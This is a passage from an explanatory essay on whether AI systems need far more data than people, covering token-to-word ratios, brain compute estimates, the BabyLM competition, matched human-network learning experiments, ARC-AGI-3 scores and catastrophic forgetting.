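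OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 500 billion tokens, and DeepMind trained Chinchilla on more than a trillion. Frank used figures like these to estimate the gap at up to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) for children and at least three for well-read adults. The gap has since widened. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Samuel Knoche's essay *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026) lists open models trained on up to 40 trillion, which is nearly seven orders of magnitude more than the 6 million words the five-year-old has heard.

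The ratio of a model's training text to a child's language experience grew 30-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 3 because developers used more text, which was available and made the models better. The ratio therefore reflects how much text a model received, not how much it needed. Knoche notes that training on the same text up to four times helps almost as much as training on an equal amount of new text, but developers usually find it more economical to add new text.

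### What the ratio compares

Experience can also be measured in ways other than counting words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that a young child has taken in far more data than any language model, because children see so much. Others have measured how much information people's behaviour contains. The table compares a person with Llama 3 in each of these ways.

| What is counted | Person | Llama 3 | Machine to person |
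|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard by early adolescence, against tokens of text | 100 million | 15 trillion | 150,000 to 1 |
| Visual input by age four, LeCun's figures | 1,150 terabytes | 30 terabytes | 1 to 38 |
| Visual input by age four, Knoche's corrections | 86 terabytes | 30 terabytes | 1 to 3 |
| Behaviour by age four, at 10 bits per second | 72 megabytes | 7.5 terabytes | 100,000 to 1 |

Tokens are often shorter than words, and allowing for this lowers the ratio to about 115,000 to 1. A larger problem with the word count is that the child and the model learned different things. Wilcox and colleagues point out that Llama 3's training text included dozens of languages, and that 17% of it was computer code. No twelve-year-old knows all that, so the ratio does not show how much experience each needed to reach the same level. Words are also a poor unit of experience, as trials were in the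 mouse experiments, because the amount someone learns from each one varies. A child who hears "cup" while her father hands her one probably learns more from it than from hearing the same word on the radio.

LeCun estimated a four-year-old's visual input by multiplying two million optic-nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second and 16,000 waking hours. Knoche objects that measurements from guinea pigs suggest about 10 bits a second per fibre, not 10 bytes, and that the second eye adds little because both eyes see mostly the same scene. With these corrections, the child's visual input is about the size of the largest open text collections, about 80 terabytes. But this measure counts all signals, whether or not they are useful, so a child who watches a washing machine for ten minutes receives nearly a gigabyte.

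Blind children are a more serious problem for any count based on vision. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to Knoche, estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that depend on a missing sense. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, similarly objects that if the volume of sensory data explained why people need so few words, people who lack most of that data should need many more.

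The figure of 10 bits a second comes from Zheng and Meister (2025), in *The unbearable slowness of being*. A fast typist, for example, produces about ten characters a second, and each carries roughly one bit because English is so predictable. At 10 bits a second, 16,000 hours comes to 72 megabytes. For a fair comparison, the table also counts only the unpredictable part of Llama 3's text, about four bits per token. However, the 10-bit rate measures what people do, while learning depends on what they take in. A child listening quietly to a story does almost nothing and may learn a lot. Zheng and Meister also estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, which would turn the 72 megabytes into 7,200 terabytes.

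### Comparing computing power

Comparisons of computing power are even more uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) examined several ways to estimate how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does. One method, based on the signals that cross synapses and the computation each might require, gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹.

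Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so a twenty-year-old's brain has performed the equivalent of 6 × 10²¹ operations if it runs at 10¹³ operations a second, or 6 × 10²⁵ if it runs at 10¹⁷. Training the largest Llama 3 model took about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is about 6,000 times the low figure and a little more than half the high one. Carlsmith's range is for the computation needed to match everything a brain does, including moving and seeing, and nobody knows what share of that goes into learning.

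The uncertainty affects practical decisions. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for a competition to train models on about as much language as a child encounters. The rules limit the text but not the computation, partly because, by some estimates, the entries probably use no more computation than a child's brain does.

### What a child starts with

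Knoche argues that most of the efficiency gap disappears once the comparison is fair. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, but she has already spent nearly two decades seeing, moving and watching other people drive. A randomly initialised network has to learn all of that too. In an experiment Knoche describes, Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game, then disguised the objects so that ladders, keys and monsters were no longer recognisable. The time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. They had finished the original game quickly largely because they already knew what ladders and keys are for.

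This explains why adults learn new tasks quickly, but not how they first learned about ladders. Part of the answer may be evolution. Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argued that much animal behaviour comes from inborn wiring. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. If that is right, some of what a network has to learn in training corresponds to what evolution built into animals, and a fair comparison should count evolution's contribution as part of the person's experience.

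It is hard to say how large that share is. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of DNA, each worth two bits, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons and 150 trillion synapses. Listing every connection would take about 36 bits per synapse to identify the receiving neuron, for a total of nearly a million times what the genome can hold. Zador made a similar calculation and concluded that the genome must contain rules for growing connections instead of a list of them.

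Short rules can still help a learner a lot. A convolutional network processes every patch of an image in the same way, a rule that takes only a few lines of code, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of the picture. The size of the genome therefore rules out a vast store of inborn knowledge but leaves room for a strong inductive bias. It doesn't settle how much evolutionary experience to count in the ratio of human to machine experience. Evolution involved an immense amount of experience over hundreds of millions of years, but no more than 750 megabytes of it can have reached a newborn through genes.

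A newborn also has a very large network. Knoche suggests that the brain's size may help explain its efficiency, because larger models need less data to reach the same accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who built Chinchilla, measured this effect. They fitted the loss of many language models with a formula, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*⁰·³⁴ + 411/*D*⁰·²⁸

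Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Under its scaling formula, its limited size adds 0.08 to the loss and its limited data adds 0.16. An infinitely large network would have no penalty for size, so it could reach the same loss with a data penalty of 0.25, which requires only 320 billion tokens. That reduces the data needed by a factor of about four, or about seven under a later correction to the formula. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Scaling hypothesis 2: are humans just more over parameterized* objects to size as the explanation on these grounds, estimating a saving of about one order of magnitude when the gap is three to six. The formula describes one kind of network, and brains may follow a different one, but it gives little reason to think that size alone explains the gap.

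### Replay, choice and teaching

If a brain replays earlier experience during rest and sleep and learns from it, it may learn from the same event many times. Machines can also reuse experience. Knoche describes EfficientZero V2, a program that learns Atari video games by replaying stored experience and planning with a learned model of the game. After the equivalent of two hours of play per game, its average score was above the human baseline, although it beat the human score on only 15 of the 26 games.

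Byrnes doubts that replay makes the comparison fairer. The chess and Go program AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. Even if 100 real games would have been enough and the program could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about it. He adds that someone absorbed in a memory is not paying attention to anything else, so replay takes the place of new experience. This argument is less persuasive for replay during sleep, because the 16,000 waking hours don't include sleep.

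The organisers of the BabyLM competition at first let a model train on the same text any number of times, reasoning that people can keep learning from their memories. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, complain that the organisers never justified this. Since 2025 the rules have allowed about ten passes through the text, because hundreds seemed implausible for a child. Ten is a reasonable compromise, but nobody knows how often a child's brain replays a sentence.

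Children also choose much of what they experience. They turn to look at things, pick them up and ask questions, whereas a language model in pretraining is given whatever text comes next. Choosing can greatly reduce how much experience a learner needs. If a learner has to find the point on a scale of 1 to 1,000 at which a machine switches from "low" to "high", she needs ten tests if she always tries the middle of the remaining range. With values chosen at random, she may need hundreds. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that active learning could in theory account for the entire gap, but that the things children actually choose are unimpressive. Those choices are hard to judge by watching, since a toddler who keeps dropping a spoon may still be learning something.

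Finally, other people teach children. Adults simplify their speech, talk about things the child can see and respond to what the child says. Frank lists this as one of three possible explanations for the gap, along with inborn structure and the senses. But Bazin and colleagues cite research on the Tsimane, a forager-farmer people in Bolivia, whose children hear very little speech addressed to them. Children do not seem to need much direct instruction to learn a language, though it may help them learn faster.

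BabyLM entrants have tried to imitate both the teaching and the sensory experience that children get. According to Gul and colleagues, none of the models that learned from a larger model's feedback did better than those trained on text without feedback, and none of those given pictures beat the organisers' own models. Chatbot corrections and captioned photographs are crude substitutes for a parent and a child's surroundings, so these failures are stronger evidence about the methods than about children.

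After all these adjustments, Knoche and Byrnes still disagree about the remaining gap. Byrnes says that no known general learning method would produce a competent driver from 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice, even though a teenager learning to drive has had no more experience than that. Knoche agrees that some ideas are missing, but expects them to resemble existing methods. He gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of driving.

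Knoche is right that the headline ratios compare unlike things. His conclusion that most of the gap disappears is less certain, because listing differences that might explain the gap doesn't establish how much each one contributes. Researchers can test part of the question by giving machines only as much language as a child gets.

### Models that read as much as a child hears

Every year since 2023, entrants in the BabyLM competition have trained a language model from scratch on no more than 100 million words, roughly what an American child hears by early adolescence, or on no more than 10 million. The best-known test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". A model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing scores 50%, and individual people agree with the answers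 about 90% of the time.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) reports some of the strongest recent results. Its models pass the text through the same layer repeatedly instead of through a stack of different layers, which allows more computation without adding many weights. The 100-million-word results below come from the largest of these models.

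| Test | Guessing | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar (BLiMP) | 50% | 72.2% | 80.7% |
| What kinds of things have which properties | 50% | 53.3% | 60.3% |
| Everyday knowledge of the world | 50% | 52.0% | 55.0% |
| Keeping track of objects as they move between boxes | 20% | 24.5% | 32.7% |

The models know a good deal of grammar and little else. This pattern is consistent overall, although the result for moving objects is doubtful because one of the models compared did better on that test with less training text. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared leading 10-million-word entries on the public leaderboard in September 2026. The entries scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP, a grammar test, and between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions, where guessing would give 37.5%. The top entry came from an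 AI system that did the research by itself, and its grammar score was still close to those of the best 2025 models.

Grammar scores were higher before the limit on rereading was introduced. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-BERT, which won in 2024, before the limit, scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% on 100 million. In Gülbahar's comparison, versions of GPT-BERT trained within the limit scored 71.7% and 79.3%. Some of that drop may come from how the researchers ran the test, but it suggests that the near-human scores depended partly on training on the same text many times.

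Training on trillions of extra words seems to improve a model's grammar surprisingly little. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, found that some small models were comparable on BLiMP, a grammar test, to a Llama model with 70 billion weights. This is the best evidence against the idea that a machine needs 150,000 times as much language as a person, since a child's amount is nearly enough for this test. The finding also holds outside English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a model that was trained on five passes through a French collection of at most 100 million words and scored 86% on a similar test of Quebec French, though scores on different tests are not strictly comparable.

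The models fall short of people much more clearly on other measures. In the 2025 competition, every model did worse than people on a set of language-understanding tasks, even after extra training on each task. The models also cannot reliably learn in context, as a child does when picking up a new game from a few instructions. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the mechanisms needed for this appear in a network only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least six times as much language as Frank's best-read twenty-year-old has encountered.

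### Rare grammar and unchildlike text

Even in grammar, BLiMP may overstate the models' ability, because it mostly tests common patterns. Linguists who believe that children have inborn knowledge of grammar point to rarer patterns. To turn "The boy who is smiling can sing" into a question, a speaker has to move the auxiliary verb "can" to the front. If a learner had concluded from simpler sentences that the first auxiliary moves, they would say "Is the boy who smiling can sing?" Children learn the right form even though they rarely hear sentences that rule out this conclusion.

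Bazin and colleagues compared how models in several studies handled such cases. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these rarer patterns, and models hardly did better than chance at forming questions, regardless of the kind or amount of training text, up to 50 million words. Children reach adult-like grammar by about five, after hearing some 50 million words. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results do not show that a learner can acquire grammar from a child's input without inborn knowledge of language. They add that the results don't prove such knowledge is necessary either, since a better network might succeed without it. For the efficiency standard, this is stronger evidence of a human advantage than the raw ratio, because the amounts of language are comparable.

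The kind of language used for training usually differs from what a child hears, and entrants can win with text that no child would hear. About 10% of the 2024 winner's training text was speech addressed to children, and the winner of the 10-million-word contest in 2025 used none. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, raised their multilingual model's score 11 points above that of the organisers' model by summarising the English text, translating it into Dutch and Chinese, and packing it more efficiently. They note that some of the child-oriented data makes models perform worse on standard tests.

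Similar networks scored the same on BLiMP, a test of common grammar, whether they were trained on conversations with children or on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently. They argue that a model of a child should be sensitive to whether its input resembles a child's. The argument has some force, but the choice of test may explain the equal scores. Both kinds of text contain plenty of common grammar, so BLiMP might miss whatever makes parents' speech useful.

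### How little of one childhood is on record

In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) studied what a machine could learn from a real child's experience, using videos from cameras worn by children aged six months to three years. They transcribed the speech in 20 English-speaking families and trained a separate model on each family's conversations, then another on all the conversations together.

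On a grammar test with a simple vocabulary, where guessing scores 50%, the single-family models averaged between 55% and 58%. The best model trained on all 20 families reached 67%. Scores on tests of world knowledge stayed at chance. Families with similar amounts of speech produced models whose scores differed by several points, and models tended to do better when the conversations had more varied and predictable structure. The team also checked whether the words that were easy for a model were the ones children learn early. The two were somewhat related, but word frequency alone predicted the children's learning at least as well.

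These scores are low, but the models had very little to learn from. The largest transcript from one family contains about 725,000 tokens and the smallest about 1,000. By Frank's estimates, a child in a talkative home hears more than 725,000 words in a month, and a child in a quiet home hears that many in about seven months. The transcripts from all 20 families total 2.8 million tokens, less than half of what the child in the quiet home would hear by age five. The main public archive of children's conversations holds about 29 million words of English, but they come from many children in studies with different methods, and the children themselves spoke some of them.

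The transcripts also contain only speech. They include the word "cup" but not the cup, the hand holding it or the look on the parent's face. Nobody can yet give a machine the full experience of one child, even for a single year, so nobody has tested how much a machine would learn from it.

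## What happens when people and machines are set the same learning task?

Researchers can't give a machine a whole childhood, but they can give a person and a machine the same short task and compare how they learn it. The comparison may still be unfair, because if the test conditions hinder one of them in a way observers don't notice, they may mistake its poor performance for a lack of ability.

### What makes a comparison fair

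Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that people who test machines should separate performance from competence, as psychologists who study infants and animals have long had to do. Performance is what a system does on a test, and competence is what it knows or is able to do. An adult who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they look longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They may know something about gravity but have poor control of their hands.

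The distinction can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, possibly because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, so his vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

Firestone sets out three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. One is to give the machine human limits. A network receives every pixel exactly, while a person's eyes blur fine detail. Engineers can alter a photograph of a cat so slightly that nobody notices, yet a network labels it a dog. Some researchers took this as proof that networks see in an utterly different way. But when a team placed a model of the retina in front of several networks and searched for alterations that still fooled them, the altered cats acquired doglike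 features, and people who glimpsed the pictures often called them dogs too.

A comparison can also give people the machine's limits. Some networks, which can only choose from a fixed list of labels, confidently label a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle". No person would say that unprompted. But when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a fixed list too, people's choices agreed with the networks' more often than chance would predict.

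Sometimes it is better to fit the task to each learner. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but if the patch is made slightly smaller, their accuracy drops sharply. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, which suggested that only people rely on distinct, all-or-nothing features. But the researchers had selected the patches by testing people. When another team selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy also dropped sharply.

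This reasoning could excuse every failure, since a machine's defenders can always blame the test. It is convincing only when someone identifies an obstacle and shows that removing it changes the result. Firestone accepts that some differences survive. His example is a study of nine networks that learned to tell whether one shape enclosed another but did little better than chance at telling whether two shapes were the same. The study attributed this failure to a basic weakness of networks that pass signals in only one direction. That explanation may have been premature, because the failure of nine networks is weak evidence about what every network of that type can learn. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that feedback connections might not be necessary for visual reasoning.

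*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. One obstacle for them is the form of the question. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that asking a model for a judgement is not equivalent to measuring the probabilities it assigns. A model could therefore pass BLiMP, which compares the probabilities of two sentences, and still answer badly when asked which one is grammatical.

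### Children and networks learn invented categories

Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, tried to follow Firestone's conditions. They taught six invented categories, such as "modis", to 24 children aged five to seven over video calls. For each category, a child saw six pairs of pictures for six seconds each. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six of the pairs, for example by saying "These are both modis", and said only "Look at these!" for any others. The child then had to pick out the modis from 12 new pictures.

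The defining feature was size, shape or surface pattern. Well-aligned pairs of pictures made this feature easy to isolate, for instance by differing in nothing else. In poorly aligned pairs, other features made it harder to isolate. The researchers trained a convolutional network on the same kinds of pairs, repeating the training from 20 random starting points. The table shows the results for two of the six combinations of labelling and alignment.

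| Defining feature | Children, one label, well aligned | Networks, one label, well aligned | Children, six labels, poorly aligned | Networks, six labels, poorly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 69% | 91% | 48% | 100% |
| Shape | 100% | 53% | 90% | 60% |
| Pattern | 100% | 68% | 82% | 93% |

Shape was easy for the children and size was hard, while the reverse was true for the networks. Extra labels helped the networks but made no reliable difference to the children. Averaged across all 18 conditions, the children scored about 84% and the networks about 81%, so judging by the averages alone, the two would seem to learn much alike.

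The children and the networks did not learn under identical conditions, although Qiu and Leong say they did. The networks went through their training pictures 200 times. They were also told whether the two pictures in an unlabelled pair belonged together, and the children were not. The scoring differed too. The children's score was the share of the six modis they picked out, so a child who pointed at every picture would apparently have got full marks, whereas the networks' score also counted mistakes on the other pictures. Each figure for the children is based on only about eight children.

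The children and the networks differed most in prior experience. The children had spent years learning nouns, many of which group things by shape, and the study with 17-month-olds showed that learning such nouns can teach a child to attend to shape. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these children and these networks had different inductive biases, but it can't show whether the children were born with theirs or which learner needs less experience.

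### The same 240 trials for people and networks

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a closer match. The researchers asked 207 adults to sort cartoon bugs into good and bad, with feedback after each answer. There were eight different bugs, which varied in their wings, antennae and body pattern. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong answer for the other two.

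Everyone had 240 trials, but in different orders. One group began with only rule-following bugs and gradually met more exceptions, another began with many exceptions and gradually met fewer, and a third saw a steady mixture. For each person, the researchers trained a small network on the same bugs in the same order. They then used each learner's answers to judge whether it had mastered the rule and the exceptions.

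| Order of training | People who mastered both | Networks that mastered both |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65% | 51% |
| Steady mixture | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions withdrawn gradually | 19% | 29% |

The order affected people and networks in the same direction. Under the steady mixture, both tended to learn the rule first and apply it to everything, which made them worse than chance on the exceptions for a while.

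The network and the people both had 240 trials, but this doesn't show that a network can learn as efficiently as a person, because the researchers had adjusted the network until it learned at a human pace. They tried different learning rates and amounts of internal noise, and kept the combination that best reproduced people's average accuracy. They also assumed that the network answered at random on 30% of trials. The task differed too. People had to look at pictures, while the network received three numbers, one for each feature, so it didn't have to find the features itself.

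The adjustments don't explain everything, because adding exceptions gradually helped the networks to learn them under 34 of the 35 combinations tried. The team's second experiment was a stricter test because it kept the learning rate and noise from the first. Learners began with a different set of bugs, which some could sort by one feature and others only by combining two. The researchers expected practice with one feature to teach learners to ignore the others, so that gradual exceptions would help them more afterwards. This happened in the networks and then in 1,027 people. Gradual exceptions raised the proportion of people who had mastered the task by the end of training from 42% to 79% among those who had practised with one feature, and from 51% to 73% among those who had practised with two.

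This is better evidence of a shared principle than a matching learning curve would be, because the theory predicted a difference between groups of people. But the principle may be quite general. Any learner that starts with a simple rule and struggles to notice what it has ignored might behave this way, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The paper states that biological systems do not learn by gradient descent. The match was also imperfect, since the gradual order made people better at the ordinary bugs but networks slightly worse.

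### Chicks in a room with one object

The people in those studies already had years of experience. Researchers can't control everything a human baby sees, but they can control what a chick sees, because a chick can look after itself from the day it hatches. *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (Garimella, Pak and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial agents with 35 chicks from an earlier experiment. The chicks hatched in darkness, and each then lived alone between two display screens. For five days, each chick saw only one virtual object, rotating in front of one background.

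Chicks become attached to the first prominent object they see and try to stay near it. This let the researchers test recognition by showing the familiar object on one screen and a new one on the other. They varied the test by using familiar and unfamiliar backgrounds and new viewing angles. The chicks preferred the familiar object in every condition. They had learned to tell the object apart from its background even though they had never seen either one without the other.

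The team built a virtual copy of the chamber and put artificial agents in it. Each agent saw through a simulated camera and earned more reward the larger the object appeared in its view. It trained for 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. The agents learned to approach the object, but their recognition depended on the background. The problem remained with larger networks, a simulated retina that responded to change, short-term memory, ten times as much training, and visual networks that others had already trained on large image collections.

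The last failure is surprising because some of those networks had separated the object from the background internally. Garimella and colleagues suspect that the agents had useful information but didn't discover which part to use. Firestone's distinction applies here, since an agent could have some of the competence and still fail the test.

From hatching, the chicks had visual surroundings closely matched to the agents', which no experiment on people has achieved. The chicks and agents still differed in their bodies and motives. A chick gets hungry, cold and curious, while an agent had one reward, which it could earn without working out where the object ended. Evolution had also prepared the chicks. Many animals seem to group together whatever moves together, which would immediately separate a rotating object from a still background. The result is good evidence that chicks start with something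 these agents lacked, but not that chicks have a better way of learning from experience. The experiment also covered only a limited selection of 2024 methods, and it tested chicks rather than people.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is the best-known current test of how quickly people and AI systems learn something new. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. A player can press a few keys or select a cell, but nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar objects such as keys, so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity.

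François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, regards intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, so the score depends on how many actions a player takes. For each level a system completes, the foundation divides a human action count, *h*, by the system's count, *a*, and squares the result:

level score = (*h*/*a*)²

A system that takes 20 actions on a level when the human figure is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system scores nothing on a level it doesn't finish. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A system that matches the human figure on the first four levels and fails the last scores 67%. Systems can score slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the human figure, but not on a whole game.

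In March 2026 the best score by a leading model was 0.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Testers stopped a model once it had taken five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that completed every level at the slowest permitted pace would have scored 4%, so the models were failing to finish almost every level, not just finishing slowly.

That changed within eight months. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in two November 2026 posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup. Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. If Fable had finished every level with the same efficiency, 79% would mean it took about an eighth more actions than the human figure. It may instead have matched people on most levels and failed others.

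Astra's two scores came from the same model, so they illustrate the gap between performance and competence. The software around a model, often called a harness, can greatly affect its score. In the foundation's early tests, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that models could perceive the games well enough, and that the harness had supplied a strategy suited to the first game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that perception matters more than planning. The 97.1% score shows that Opus could read the grid in one game, but it could still have trouble with perception in others.

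The foundation keeps harnesses designed for its games off the official leaderboard because, it argues, they add human intelligence to the machine's. This is sensible when a harness contains hints, but less clearly so when it only lets a model keep notes or remember earlier moves, since a person does both without help.

The November scores show that a trained model can now discover the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game in nearly as few moves as a successful human player, which refutes a common form of the complaint about data. The model learns in context, while it plays, as a person does when picking up a game in an evening.

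The score doesn't include the experience that made this possible. A model may have practised on millions of puzzles in training before its first counted action. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used the right names for the colours in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had given it only numbers and had not mentioned ARC. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation scores models on private games designed to differ from the public ones, which prevents memorisation but not practice on other games. People's scores also leave out the decades of experience they bring. Thinking isn't scored either, because the foundation counts only actions that affect the game, so a model may reason at any length between moves without adding to its count.

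### Learning something new without losing the old

An ARC game lasts about 20 minutes at most, and the bug experiment took about as long. People also have to retain what they learn for years while they learn other things. This is called continual learning, and it is hard for artificial networks because of catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains on a new task can abruptly lose its ability to do an old one.

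Suppose a network estimates café bills by adding one weight for coffee and one for cake, both starting at zero. It first trains on customers who buy both for £6, and gradient descent raises the two weights equally, to 3 and 3. It then trains only on customers who buy just a coffee, for £2. The coffee weight falls to 2 and the cake weight stays at 3, so the network now estimates £5 for both, which is £1 too low. Weights of 2 and 4 would have fitted every customer. A person would probably notice that the cake must cost £4.

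The network could represent both facts, so the order of training caused the problem. If the two kinds of customer alternate, each correction for coffee and cake raises both weights, each correction for coffee alone lowers the coffee weight again, and the weights settle at 2 for coffee and 4 for cake. In a large network, a new task can change millions of weights that old tasks depend on. Developers avoid much of the damage by mixing all their data during training, but they can't do this with data that arrive after release.

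People forget too, but usually less abruptly. In a 1959 experiment, Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had people learn a list of word pairs, then a second list that paired the same cue words with new partners. Afterwards they could still recall about half of the first list. When Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a network a similar task in 1989, it lost the first list almost completely. People can also relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, which suggests that some of it survives. The mouse experiment, in which a lost fear returned when researchers shone light on the labelled cells, suggests the same.

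The contrast is less sharp in the experiment with bugs. People who saw many exceptions early and none at the end did badly on them, which Rubruck and colleagues think may be catastrophic forgetting in humans. The networks also did badly, but another 48 mixed trials removed their disadvantage. People didn't get the extra trials, so nobody knows whether they would have recovered as easily.

The main theory of how brains avoid the problem is complementary learning systems, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995. They suggested that the hippocampus quickly records individual experiences, using separate groups of neurons so that one memory doesn't overwrite another, while the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex, which can then learn them mixed in with older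 ones. In the café example, the hippocampus would replay the day's coffees at night, and the cortex would learn them along with last month's cakes.

The theory explains why people with damage to the hippocampus can lose the ability to form new memories of events while keeping many old ones. It also fits evidence cited by Rubruck and colleagues that the hippocampus is important for learning exceptions to a rule. Their network had nothing like the division of labour between brain regions that the theory describes, and they expect that adding one would bring it closer to people. But the theory doesn't specify which synapses should change, or how the brain chooses what to replay. Later work has also complicated the idea that the cortex learns slowly, since animals seem able to learn new facts quickly when these fit something they already know.

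Engineers have used replay for years, storing old examples and mixing them with new ones. Another approach avoids the problem by keeping the model's weights fixed. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?*, Zhao, Fountas and Wang (2026) let a language model learn this way from 72 videos about chess openings. A second program watches each video and writes questions that the model can't yet answer. The system then writes a textbook that covers the gaps, and keeps each revision only if the model answers more of the questions correctly. To answer a new question, the model reads the table of contents and opens the chapters it needs.

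The model's scores rose steadily as it processed more videos. The textbook improved its score on held-out questions by up to 91% relative to the same model without it. When the two versions played each other, the one with the textbook came out of the opening in the stronger position 69% of the time, according to a chess engine. The method also worked for software tutorials, with 49.7% of new questions answered correctly, 10.9 percentage points more than with the strongest alternative.

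This is real learning after training, as it was when Tablan's team let a model write rules for bank-customer tasks, and a new chapter can't overwrite the model's weights. But the model is more like a student who may take notes into every exam than one who has absorbed the material, because it has to recognise which chapter is relevant and spend time reading it whenever it is needed. The experiment also covered only two subjects and didn't follow the model over a long period of use. A proper comparison would require teaching people and machines a series of skills over weeks or months and then testing the first skill again, which none of the matched experiments described here did.

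### Who are the humans?

All these comparisons need a human baseline, and a badly chosen one can make a machine look much better or worse than it is. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, gives the example of a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to medical questions with answers doctors had posted on Reddit. Assessors rated 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, against 22% of the doctors'. The doctors were answering strangers on a public forum, so the study shows little about how they would answer a patient in a clinic.

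Other critics make the opposite mistake of scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". If irrelevant details mislead a language model, critics should check how often the same details mislead people before concluding that the model doesn't really reason.

Ying and colleagues reviewed how benchmark designers use human data and made five recommendations. Designers should collect answers from enough real people, compare a model with the whole spread of those answers, and let each person express degrees of belief. They should also base the test on a theory of the ability in question, and use tasks as rich as the ones people face in life. To show why these recommendations matter, the team took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks about common sense, morality and social understanding,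 and gave them to 117 people.

On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. On a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A model that scored 90% on that test would seem far better than people, but it would mainly have learned the opinions of whoever wrote the answers. These figures may overstate how often people disagree with official answers, because Ying and colleagues chose benchmarks where disagreement was likely and had participants answer with sliders instead of picking one option. The figures don't apply to questions with provable answers. Ying and colleagues also say their advice may not suit tests like ARC-AGI, which they think are aimed at the level of the best human reasoners.

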